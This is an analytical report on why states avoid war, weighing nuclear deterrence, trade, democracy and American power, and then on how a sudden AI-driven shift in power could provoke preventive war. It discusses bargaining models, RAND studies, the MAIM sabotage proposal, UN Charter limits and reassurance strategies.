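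If nuclear deterrence keeps the peace, nuclear-armed rivals should avoid all-out war with each other, while other states should fight about as often as before. Smaller clashes between nuclear rivals might increase. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that a limited conventional attack looks safer when both sides feel sure nobody will start a nuclear war. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. Robert Jervis doubted it, because no attacker can be sure that a limited war will stay limited.

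*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) supports Snyder with a model in which the temptation to strike first depends on the other side's second-strike capability and on what each side expects the other to do. When that temptation is strong, conventional war becomes much less likely. In data on nuclear-armed states, conventional conflict was more common when the nuclear balance was more stable.

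Robert Powell reached a similar prediction for a different reason. In his 2015 model, a state that uses more conventional force is more likely to win a limited war, but also more likely to set off a nuclear one. A strong defender may therefore hold back part of its army, which gives a weaker but more determined rival room for a small attack. The weaker state can start a small war because nuclear escalation is likely enough to restrain the stronger one, whereas Snyder argued that small wars happen because escalation is unlikely.

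### Kargil and the four days of May 2025

Pakistan's seizure of mountain positions near Kargil in 1999 looks like Powell's case. In *Limited Conflicts Under the Nuclear Umbrella*, which draws on interviews with officers and officials on both sides, Tellis, Fair and Medby (2001) write that Pakistan probably had several motives, including to avenge its defeat in 1971, to revive a flagging insurgency in Kashmir, and to exploit the nuclear capability it had confirmed a year earlier. Scholars disagree about the nuclear motive. Ankit Panda and Vipin Narang think the weapons emboldened Pakistan for a while without improving its results, but War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* denies that they emboldened it at all.

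India used artillery and aircraft but kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) shows how hard it is to know why. India's army chief said the government held back to win international support, while the political scientist Sumit Ganguly inferred that the main reason was fear of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The available evidence cannot settle the question. The restraint might not have lasted. According to *The Kargil Conflict*, an encyclopedia entry, Indian troops were within days of opening a second front across the line.

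On 4 July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, went to Washington for help. Riedel, who was working in the White House, recalls in *How the 1999 Kargil conflict redefined US-India ties* that President Clinton told Sharif to withdraw or take the public blame for the war. American intelligence had told Clinton that Pakistan was risking nuclear war. UCDP attributes Pakistan's withdrawal that month to heavy losses and a lack of international support. In *Remembering Sandy Berger and the day he saved the world*, Riedel credits Clinton's national security adviser with averting a nuclear war, but according to the encyclopedia entry the fighting never came close to one.

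Tellis and colleagues predicted an "ugly stability" afterwards, in which Pakistan would avoid another Kargil but keep supporting insurgents. India blamed Pakistan for the attack on tourists in Kashmir in April 2025. On 7 May it struck nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups, deliberately avoiding Pakistani military targets. According to the political scientist Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), Pakistan probably shot down several Indian aircraft within hours, and the clash could have ended there, with both governments claiming success.

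Instead, Pakistan apparently sent waves of drones that night, and India replied by attacking air-defence radars. Because Pakistan denied sending the drones, its public saw India's reply as a new attack. On the night of 9–10 May, India hit at least eleven sites, including an airbase in the same military district as Pakistan's nuclear planners. Pakistan fired conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles at India for the first time.

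On 8 May Vice President J.D. Vance called the war "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after receiving what officials described as alarming intelligence, he phoned India's prime minister. Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief and seems to have secured his agreement to pursue a ceasefire. On the morning of 10 May Pakistan announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, but three hours later its defence minister said there was no meeting. That afternoon the two armies agreed over their hotline to stop fighting. Trump credited American mediation, while India insists that the two sides settled it themselves.

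Nuclear fear is a good explanation for why neither side launched a ground offensive or tried to hold territory, and why no piloted aircraft seems to have crossed the border. But these limits have shifted. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* describes India raising the intensity over three crises between 2016 and 2025. A crisis that ends safely may persuade both governments that they can go further next time. Both fights also ended amid American pressure, so neither is evidence that deterrence was enough on its own.

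### Statistics and near-misses

In the best-known statistical test, *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) found that war was less likely when both states in a pair had nuclear weapons, and more likely when only one did. Bell and Miller (2015) revisited the question in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, using methods they considered more suitable, and found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars. Earlier work had implied that they were 2.7 million times less likely.

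Even a record with no wars at all could not justify a number that large. Bailo and Goldsmith count 44 nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010, with a combined 1,115 years of history. If the true risk were one war in every 370 of those years, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. So even if pairs without nuclear weapons went to war every year, the data could not establish that nuclear pairs were more than about 370 times safer. Whether nuclear pairs fought any wars in this period depends on Kargil, which was a war if UCDP is right that more than 1,000 people died, but not if the encyclopedia's figure of about 700 is correct.

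Bailo and Goldsmith also object to the comparison group. Most of its pairs of countries had no reason to fight, like those Braumoeller left out of his count, so they are a poor guide to what India and Pakistan would have done without the bomb. They instead built an artificial India–Pakistan from a weighted mix of other pairs with a similar history of conflict before 1990, the year they count Pakistan as becoming a nuclear power. After 1990, the real pair fought more than the artificial one. Bailo and Goldsmith found no such increase for China and India or for North Korea and the United States, so the paradox held in only one of three cases.

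Nuclear rivals may also do more of their fighting through proxies. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict, and suggests that earlier studies had mixed results because they overlooked it. The superpowers' long record of arming each other's enemies fits this finding.

Some of the peace may have been luck. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some later accounts, the captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.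 Nobody designed either system to depend on those two men's judgment, though one can also read the incidents as evidence that safeguards worked, since a person was there to catch the error.

The absence of nuclear war does not show that the risk was tiny. If it had been 1 percent a year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would be 0.99^77, or about 46 percent. At the same annual risk, the chance of a nuclear war within the next hundred years would be about 63 percent. Annual risks above about 4 percent fit the record poorly, but we can hardly tell from it whether the risk was 1 percent or almost zero.

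Deterrence therefore requires both governments to know that enough weapons would survive any first strike to retaliate, which a large arsenal alone does not guarantee. Without that assurance, a government facing a false alarm would find it much harder to hold off launching.

### Trade

War usually interrupts trade between the two sides, and the lost trade is part of what a country gives up by fighting. Suppose a government expects to gain $10 billion from seizing a province and to spend $8 billion on the war. If it would also lose $5 billion in trade, fighting would leave it $3 billion worse off than peace.

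Governments can also use trade to show how serious they are in a dispute. Some wars start because one side wrongly thinks the other is bluffing. A government that cuts off profitable trade accepts a loss that a bluffer would probably avoid, and it can do so without moving any troops. Countries that trade little cannot send this signal and may have to use force to show they are serious.

Both arguments predict less war between countries that trade heavily, at least when neither could easily replace the other as a trading partner. In 2008 the economists Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found that trade between two countries lowered their risk of war with each other, but that openness to trade with the rest of the world raised it. The standard counterexample is Britain and Germany, which were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

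Reverse causation is a problem for all studies of whether trade prevents war, because merchants and investors avoid countries they expect to be at war. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that trade reduced minor disputes, fatal disputes and wars, but other researchers found no effect on war. In 2021 Chen proposed that potential attackers are deterred by their trade with the target's military allies, who might retaliate by cutting off that trade. In data for 1951–2010, states with more of this trade started fewer disputes, including fewer fatal ones.

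Choi (2024), in *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?*, reran Chen's analysis for full-scale wars. The effect was no longer statistically significant, and Choi concluded that trade and alliances together do not prevent war. Direct trade between the two sides had no statistically significant association with either disputes or wars.

That conclusion is too strong for these estimates. Choi's central estimate of the effect on war is nearly four times as large as the estimate for fatal disputes, but much less certain because wars are rare. Choi seems to measure trade as a percentage of the attacker's GDP. If so, an increase of ten percentage points would roughly halve the odds of war, with a 95 percent interval running from an 80 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. The result is therefore compatible with either a large effect or none. The effect was significant in one of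 Choi's nine robustness checks, but one such result in nine tries is not very surprising.

Chen's main historical example is also weak. Argentina's net trade rose after it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, which he takes as a sign that Britain's allies did not retaliate. But net trade is exports minus imports, so it can rise because imports collapse, and the European Community banned Argentine imports within weeks of the invasion. His other example, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, is more informative. Kuwait had no major military allies, yet 35 countries joined the coalition against Iraq and the Security Council imposed a near-total embargo. Formal alliances are a poor guide to who will retaliate, so Chen's measure may miss some of the trade that a cautious attacker would worry about.

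Trade restrains a government from going to war only if the government expects the trade to continue while it stays at peace. After the United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941, Japan had much less trade left to lose by attacking. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though the European Union was its largest trading partner. Putin may have expected Europe to keep buying Russian gas, or he may have cared more about Ukraine than about the money.

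### Democracy

Democracies have rarely, if ever, fought wars against one another. Whether the few doubtful cases are exceptions mostly depends on which governments count as democratic. The usual explanation is that voters bear the burden of wars and can remove the leaders who start them. Leaders who answer to voters may also find it harder to back down from a public threat, which makes their threats more believable and bluffing less common. Another explanation is that democratic governments extend their habits of compromise to each other but not to dictators.

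If the first explanation is right, democracies should be more peaceful towards all other states. Choi's estimates only partly support this. More democratic states started fewer disputes, including fatal ones, but not significantly fewer wars. They were less often the target of a war, but not significantly less often the target of lesser disputes.

Something other than democracy may explain why democracies rarely fight each other. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa argued in 1995 that the pattern was clear only after 1945, when most democracies had a common enemy in the Soviet Union. There were few democracies before then, so a lack of wars between them was less remarkable. Douglas Gibler has argued that settled borders lead to both democracy and peace, because a country without a threat on its frontier needs a smaller army, can more easily become democratic, and has less to fight its neighbours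 about. The finding that neighbours with agreed borders became less likely to go to war fits his argument, though it does not rule out a separate effect of democracy.

The 1999 Kargil war is an awkward case for the claim that democracies rarely fight each other, because India and Pakistan both had elected prime ministers. But Riedel says that Pakistani generals led by Pervez Musharraf planned the operation, and Musharraf overthrew Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif later that year. Elections do little to restrain a war if the people planning it do not answer to the elected government.

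Democracy also cannot explain peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, and only a limited share of the world's states are democracies. Sweden's V-Dem Institute counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies in 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. That means about 24 percent of all pairs of states consist of two democracies. If ten democracies became autocracies, the share would fall to about 19 percent, because each of them had formed a pair with every other democracy.

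If democracy reduces war by making leaders accountable, whether a country is called a democracy matters less than who can stop a war. Voters need to know what their government is doing and be able to punish it, and civilians have to control the army. A country can keep holding elections after it has lost much of this accountability and control.

### American power

The United States emerged from the Second World War as the strongest state and promised to defend dozens of others. An attacker that expects to fight the United States as well as its intended victim has a strong reason not to attack. The same promises restrain allies. Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon nuclear weapons programmes, and a government that depends on American support takes a large risk if it starts a war that Washington opposes. American troops in Germany and Japan also gave those countries' neighbours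 less reason to fear that either would rearm and attack again.

If this account is right, countries with American guarantees should suffer fewer attacks and start fewer wars, though the United States itself could remain as warlike as ever. No foreign army has conquered a NATO member since the alliance began in 1949. Russia invaded Ukraine, which had no guarantee, rather than the Baltic states, which did, though it may simply have wanted Ukraine more. The finding that the fall in state death depends on richer countries, many of them American allies, also fits this account.

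Fuhrmann and Sechser examined nuclear guarantees in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, using data on foreign deployments from 1950 to 2000. A formal alliance with a nuclear power appeared to deter attacks, but stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory added no detectable protection. Choi, by contrast, found that neither a defence pact with the United States nor NATO membership was significantly related to whether a state became the target of a war. His data contain few wars, so a real benefit could be hard to detect. The United States also tends to protect countries that face a threat, which can make guarantees look less useful than they are.

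American influence also reaches states without an American security guarantee, as it did India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025. In July 2025 Trump threatened to withhold trade deals from Thailand and Cambodia while they were fighting, and they agreed to a ceasefire two days later. Outside pressure had stopped the fighting without resolving the border dispute, and the ceasefire broke down in December.

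The American attacks on Venezuela and Iran in 2026 make the theory a less reassuring account of the long peace, but they do not contradict it, since it never required the United States to be peaceful. Trump's threats over Greenland are a more direct problem, because the island belongs to Denmark, a NATO member, and a guarantee is less valuable to an ally whose land the protector wants. Iran's strikes on Gulf states that host American forces showed that bases meant to deter attacks can also attract them when the United States goes to war.

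The United States has a mixed record of restraining its allies. In June 2025 it joined Israel's war on Iran instead of holding Israel back. After a ceasefire that month, Trump publicly told Israel to recall its aircraft, and Israel scaled down the strike it had planned. Washington had influence over Israel but did not consistently use it to prevent war. An American security guarantee deters attackers if they believe it, but it restrains an ally only if the ally thinks the United States might withhold help.

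### What each explanation needs

The Cold War rivalry is a better test of these explanations than Western Europe, where countries trade heavily with each other, have democratic governments and enjoy American protection all at once. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little, only one was a democracy, and no stronger power protected them both. Of the four explanations, only nuclear deterrence could have done much to restrain both countries, so it is the best candidate for why they never fought a general war, though we can't rule out luck from a single case. Deterrence does much less to explain peace between states that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector. Trade, democracy and settled borders probably matter more there.

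Each explanation holds only under a particular condition:

- Nuclear deterrence needs arsenals that can survive a first strike.
- Peace through trade needs exchange that both sides value and expect to continue.
- Democratic peace needs governments that answer to the people who would bear the costs of war.
- Peace through American power needs guarantees that allies and potential attackers both believe.

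## How a shift of power through AI could lead to war

Nuclear weapons, trade, accountable government and American security guarantees give governments reasons to prefer peace. But war was destructive before any of these existed, and states still fought. To judge whether AI could cause wars that these restraints now prevent, we need to know why governments fight when a deal would leave both better off.

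### Why states fail to reach a bargain

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard answer in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1, such as a province. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war does damage worth a to A and b to B. On average, A gets p − a from fighting and B gets 1 − p − b. A therefore prefers any settlement that gives it more than p − a, and B prefers any that gives A less than p + b. Since war always does some damage to both sides, there is a range of settlements that both prefer to fighting. If p is 0.6 and the damage to each side is 0.1, any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war.

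Greed or hostility alone therefore cannot explain a war, because greedy and hostile states also want to avoid the losses from fighting. Fearon thought bargaining failed for two main reasons. One is private information. Suppose A has a secret weapon and knows that its chance of winning is 0.7, while B thinks it is 0.4. With the same losses from fighting as before, A will refuse anything below 0.6 and B will offer no more than 0.5. A could reveal the weapon, but B might then find a defence against it. A could also say that it is strong, but B might not believe it, because weak states say the same.

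The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but one side cannot trust the other to keep it later. This can cause a war even when both know exactly how strong the other is. The danger is greatest when one state is gaining power, because it cannot easily convince the other that it won't demand more once it is stronger. Fearon also considered disputes over things that cannot be divided, such as a holy site, but he thought states could usually find something else to trade.

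### A worked example

Suppose today's stake is worth 1 and the future stake is worth V. State A's chance of winning a war against state B is p1 today and will later rise to p2. Fighting reduces B's payoff by c each time, and a war today would settle both stakes for good.

If B fights now, its expected payoff is (1 + V)(1 − p1) − c. If it keeps the peace, the most A can give it today is all of today's stake, which is worth 1. Later, A will concede only what B could get by fighting then, which is V(1 − p2) − c, or nothing if that number is negative. The most B can get from peace is therefore 1 + max(0, V(1 − p2) − c).

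Suppose V is 9, p1 is 0.5, p2 is 0.9 and c is 1. Fighting now gives B 10 × 0.5 − 1, or 4. Fighting later would give B 9 × 0.1 − 1, or −0.1, so B could not credibly threaten to fight and A would concede nothing. Peace is therefore worth only 1 to B, and B attacks now because fighting is worth 4.

War leaves both sides worse off than a deal could. A can expect 5 from the war, minus its own costs, and B can expect 4. If A instead gave B today's stake and 3.5 of the future 9, A would have 5.5 and B would have 4.5. B would accept these terms if it believed that A would keep them, but once A's chance of winning has risen to 0.9, nothing forces A to hand over the 3.5.

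If c is 6, as in a nuclear war, B's payoff from fighting now is −1, so B keeps the peace even though it expects to get nothing later. With these numbers, B attacks only if c is less than 4.

B's beliefs about the future also matter. Suppose B thinks A's chance of winning may stay at 0.5 instead of rising. The table shows how likely the shift has to seem before B attacks.

| Cost of war to B | Value to B of fighting now | Value to B of peace if the shift is certain | B attacks if it thinks the chance of a shift is above |
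|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | never attacks |

A smaller shift is less likely to lead to war. If the war costs B 1 and A's chance of winning will rise only to 0.55, peace is worth 4.05 to B, slightly more than the 4 it could expect from fighting. A slow shift is therefore less dangerous than a sudden one of the same total size, because A can compensate B at each step.

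### What advanced AI would change

Advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work, could make both of Fearon's problems worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Rivals may therefore disagree about who is stronger. One may also have secretly broken into the other's military networks, leaving both to enter a war expecting to win. It could not prove this access by showing how it got in without giving its rival a chance to shut it out.

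In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before advanced AI arrives, when governments have to guess at their rivals' progress. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed is itself dangerous because it encourages companies and governments to cut corners on safety.

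Openness would help with the problem of private information, but it could make a commitment problem worse. In the example, if B would lose 3 in a war and thinks A has a 20 percent chance of becoming dominant, B keeps the peace. But B attacks if better intelligence convinces it that A is certain to become dominant.

AI could create a severe commitment problem because it can help develop better AI. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a small lead could grow quickly. Rendall and colleagues think this process may already have begun, because AI engineering now relies heavily on AI coding agents. At the extreme, the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals. Against a nuclear-armed rival, such a lead would also have to remove the threat of retaliation.

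A state that breaks a treaty today risks sanctions, lost trade and hostile alliances. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore these, so its rivals would have little reason to rely on promises it made before gaining that advantage. American advocates of racing have sometimes added to this distrust by publicly describing what they hope to gain, which gives Chinese officials reason to worry about American intentions. For example, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

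### RAND's studies of preventive attack

RAND, an American research organization that does much of its work for the US government, has produced the most detailed assessments of this danger. Most use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for roughly what this report calls advanced AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considered three scenarios for preventive war. It concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's monopoly. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions.

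Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, lists the study's four variables in the newsletter *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in power, how well preventive action would work, the losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last includes the fear that the rival will make extreme demands once it is stronger. The worked example assumes that the rival will make such demands and that a war would settle the matter permanently. Bombing data centres, the buildings that house the computers for developing and running AI, might delay the rival by only a year or two. The attacker would then have fought a war and still face the shift in power.

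Although a state with a monopoly on advanced AI has less to fear than one that is falling behind, it may be more willing to attack because it is more likely to win. Suppose that B already has advanced AI and a 0.9 chance of winning, which will fall to 0.5 when A catches up. B attacks if its losses from war would be less than 8, twice the limit for a state that fears falling behind. If this is right, Americans who worry about a Chinese attack on their AI companies should also worry about what their own government might do to stay ahead.

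According to Clark, the study found the risk highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think change will be rapid and the first state to develop it will keep its lead. He points out that explaining to leaders how powerful AI could become might therefore make them more likely to start a war. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote a chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises a leading state not to oversell AI's military potential when its rival is insecure, though he admits that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell it. Withholding information from leaders would also leave them unprepared, and a rival government might reach the same conclusions by itself.

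In a July 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues considered six ways AI could cause a major war and judged that it probably would not. Mueller argues in his chapter that AI would first have to give leaders a new motive to attack, such as insecurity, hubris or a belief that they were invincible, and that deterrence would then have to fail. Hostility between states has always been common, but interstate wars are rare because leaders usually decide that the risks are too great. Mueller also thinks AI is unlikely, at least in the near term, to take control of weapons on a large scale and start a war on its own.

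His argument is persuasive about a deliberate large war between nuclear powers. It is weaker for cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations, as he acknowledges, because an attacker may expect them to be cheap and hard to trace. A government could choose one of these without intending a war, and its rival could retaliate.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) uses game theory to examine what the United States and China would do in such a race. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by turning on the other, whatever the other does. For example, each country might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if each sabotages the other's AI programme. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Sabotage scores higher against both a cooperative rival (4 instead of 3) and a saboteur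 (1 instead of 0), so both countries choose it and get 1 each instead of 3. These numbers are only illustrative, but both countries also choose sabotage in Root's first model, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

Root then added "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each made the rivalry worse. Repetition normally helps rivals cooperate, because each can punish the other's cheating in the next round. It helps much less if a single round could make one of them too strong to punish. Cooperation became possible when he added dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. An earlier RAND model treats the race as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks of going faster.

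These models show which beliefs lead to which choices, but we cannot learn the real payoffs from them. If sabotage would probably lead to war, for example, it might be worth less than 3 to the saboteur, and the dilemma would disappear.

### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to prevent war. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

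Under MAIM, if a state tried to dominate others by building superintelligence alone, its rivals would disable the project. They might secretly sabotage the training that gives its AI models their abilities, or physically attack its data centres. Rivals would have reason to act whether or not the state could control its AI, since they would be at the state's mercy if it could and might be threatened by the AI itself if it couldn't. Knowing that rivals would respond this way, no state would make the attempt. MAIM is attractive as an answer to the commitment problem because B would not have to trust A's promises if it could stop A from becoming dominant.

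Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published a critique of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the same month. Mazarr repeats their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The first is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong argument against relying on air strikes, but a weaker one against covert sabotage, which might need to reach only the leading project. However, covert sabotage cannot deter a victim that mistakes it for a technical fault, and it may start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent if the victim can trace it.

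Mazarr also argues that there is no clear point at which a rival should attack. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable event, whereas a government using MAIM would have to act on a forecast about a rival's research. If each of two governments had a 5 percent chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other was about to achieve dominance, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten years would be about 64 percent. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". This seems the proposal's most serious problem, and better intelligence would help only if there were a recognizable threshold to look for.

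Despite its similar name, MAIM also differs from mutual assured destruction because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first. The Cold War balance was stable because neither side could gain by doing so. Mazarr adds that MAIM could reward speed, since a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to block an attack.

He prefers to make AI programmes harder to destroy, by hiding, dispersing and defending data centres, and to prepare society for attacks and accidents involving AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue for getting through the transition safely instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. The study that Clark quotes also recommends dispersing and hardening data centres.

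Resilience conflicts directly with MAIM, which works only if each side's AI programme stays vulnerable. Supporters of MAIM could reply that without the option of limited sabotage, a state must either accept its rival's dominance or start a larger war. But if that war would be nuclear, the state would probably not start it. Resilience therefore seems safer between nuclear powers, though it does not reassure a state that fears what its rival will do with a lead. It is also expensive, and Mueller doubts that private companies would willingly sacrifice efficiency for it.

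### Whether the Charter would permit an attack on an AI project

Bombing a data centre in another country is a use of force under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, and so is a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. Corrupting a training run without damaging any equipment might not count as a use of force, although it could still violate other rules, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs.

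Self-defence would not normally justify an attack to stop the training of an AI system, because training is not an armed attack and the strike would usually be preventive. Mueller writes in a note to his chapter that preventive war is usually illegal, citing the earlier RAND study by Mueller, Castillo and colleagues, *Striking First* (2006). The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear facilities, including the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 and Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The Security Council unanimously condemned the Osirak bombing as a violation of the UN Charter.

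The argument would change if the rival were already using AI in an armed attack or were clearly about to. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel. Once a war is under way, it also matters whether a particular data centre is a lawful military target.

The Charter also forbids threats of force. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that threatening force is unlawful if using it in the same circumstances would be. A state that tried to deter its rivals by promising to bomb any that came close to superintelligence would have to make that threat known, so it would probably break the law before it attacked anything. The Security Council could authorize an attack, but the United States and China would each veto an attack on its own facilities.

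The law would probably not stop a great power that believed its survival was at stake. It might make allies less willing to help with a large attack, but it would do little to prevent a secret attack, which needs no public justification.

### Promising not to exploit a lead

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose if the usual reasons for racing are correct. Advocates of an American race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But then China would also understand that an American project threatened its survival, and might attack before the United States finished it, gambling that a limited attack, perhaps with conventional or cyber weapons, would not lead to nuclear war. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand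 the advantage superintelligence would bring, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win. In the last case, the race would be close, and the United States might lose it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state gets 4 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 3 if it races alone and 0 if only the other races. Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint because even the winner risks war, loss of control over its AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore want an agreement that both sides can verify.

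The argument is effective against people who share its assumptions, but its ranking of outcomes is disputable. A government that is confident it can control superintelligence and fend off an attack may value winning at more than 4, which turns the situation back into a prisoner's dilemma. The people running a race are likely to be unusually confident that they can do both.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could try, without an agreement, to convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made that easy. They call such a threat "trampling". One approach is to ensure that the United States would suffer if it broke its promise, for example by promising publicly and so putting its reputation at risk. Another is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that would make trampling very difficult or impossible afterwards. Their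 options include writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI systems behave, and using hardware to keep AI from having certain capabilities.

They acknowledge two serious problems. First, a penalty that looks large today may look small once AI has made the country much richer and stronger. In the worked example, A promises to leave B 3.5 of a future worth 9, so A gains up to 3.5 by breaking that promise. If the future were worth 90 and B's promised share were the same, A would gain up to 35, and a penalty just large enough to deter A before would be a tenth of what is needed. Second, intentions change. New leaders may take office, or the same leaders may become more ambitious when they see what they could do with their power. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other governments might no longer be able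 to.

Patell and Guest reply that the promise may not need to be fully convincing. The rival, B, may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to trample B. Suppose B puts these chances at 70, 60 and 50 percent. The combined chance of being trampled is then 21 percent, which is enough to make B attack in the first two rows of the table. If American promises reduced the last number from 50 to 30 percent, the combined chance would fall below 13 percent, and B would keep the peace in every row. Rivals might also expect to catch up eventually, and the promise would then have to last only until they did.

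This is a good argument for attempting reassurance, but weak promises help only when the rival is already unsure. Mueller notes that reputations change slowly and that governments trust actions over words. After attacking Venezuela and Iran in 2026, the United States would find it harder to convince anyone that it would respect other states' sovereignty once it was even stronger.

Some Americans might also ask why their country should make concessions to its adversaries. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would benefit from avoiding a preventive war, and that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. It would not be enough for the government to say that private companies are building the AI, since Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power.

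Mazarr suggests that the United States and China take a more modest first step by formally promising not to attack each other's AI programmes. This promise is easier to define than one about how to use future power, but a state that feared for its survival would have a strong reason to break it.

### Reasons to doubt that AI would shift power so sharply

Fearon, whose work underlies much of the case for worrying about such a shift, doubts that AI could produce a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even a state with far better weapons and factories could not safely invade a country with well-protected nuclear forces, or coerce it much over anything vital. He thinks better surveillance and targeting would probably help defenders in conventional war, because attackers are exposed when they cross open ground. Cyberattacks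 might even make leaders more cautious, since no government could be sure its own systems would work when needed. He allows that a state that could disable its rival's networks while protecting its own might gain a large advantage, at least temporarily.

Inventions also take time to affect military power, because engineers have to design new weapons, factories have to produce them, and soldiers have to learn to use them. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with no single moment at which one state gains control. If so, rivals would have time to respond, and the worked example suggests that a gradual shift is easier to bargain over.

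How reassuring this is depends on how fast AI advances. Mueller's view in 2025 that AGI would not arrive before the 2030s is not a safe basis for policy. Rendall and colleagues note forecasts that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Factories and armies would still cause delays, but cyberattacks depend much less on either.

Espionage could also shorten a lead. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that American AI projects are unlikely to be secure enough to stop China from tracking their technical progress. Such tracking would reduce private information, and if China could also copy what it found, any American monopoly might be brief. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States develop the technology first and then put it to better use. A government with that plan would have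 good reason to spy on American laboratories but little to gain by destroying them. Yet a leader who expects to lose a monopoly through theft may feel more pressure to use it quickly.

Leaders who don't expect a sudden shift of power have no reason to start a war over one. Mazarr finds that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as inventing it. IAPS reports that influential people in China are more doubtful than those in the United States that language models will lead to superintelligence. As of October 2026, Rendall and colleagues did not think China was yet set on racing to build it.

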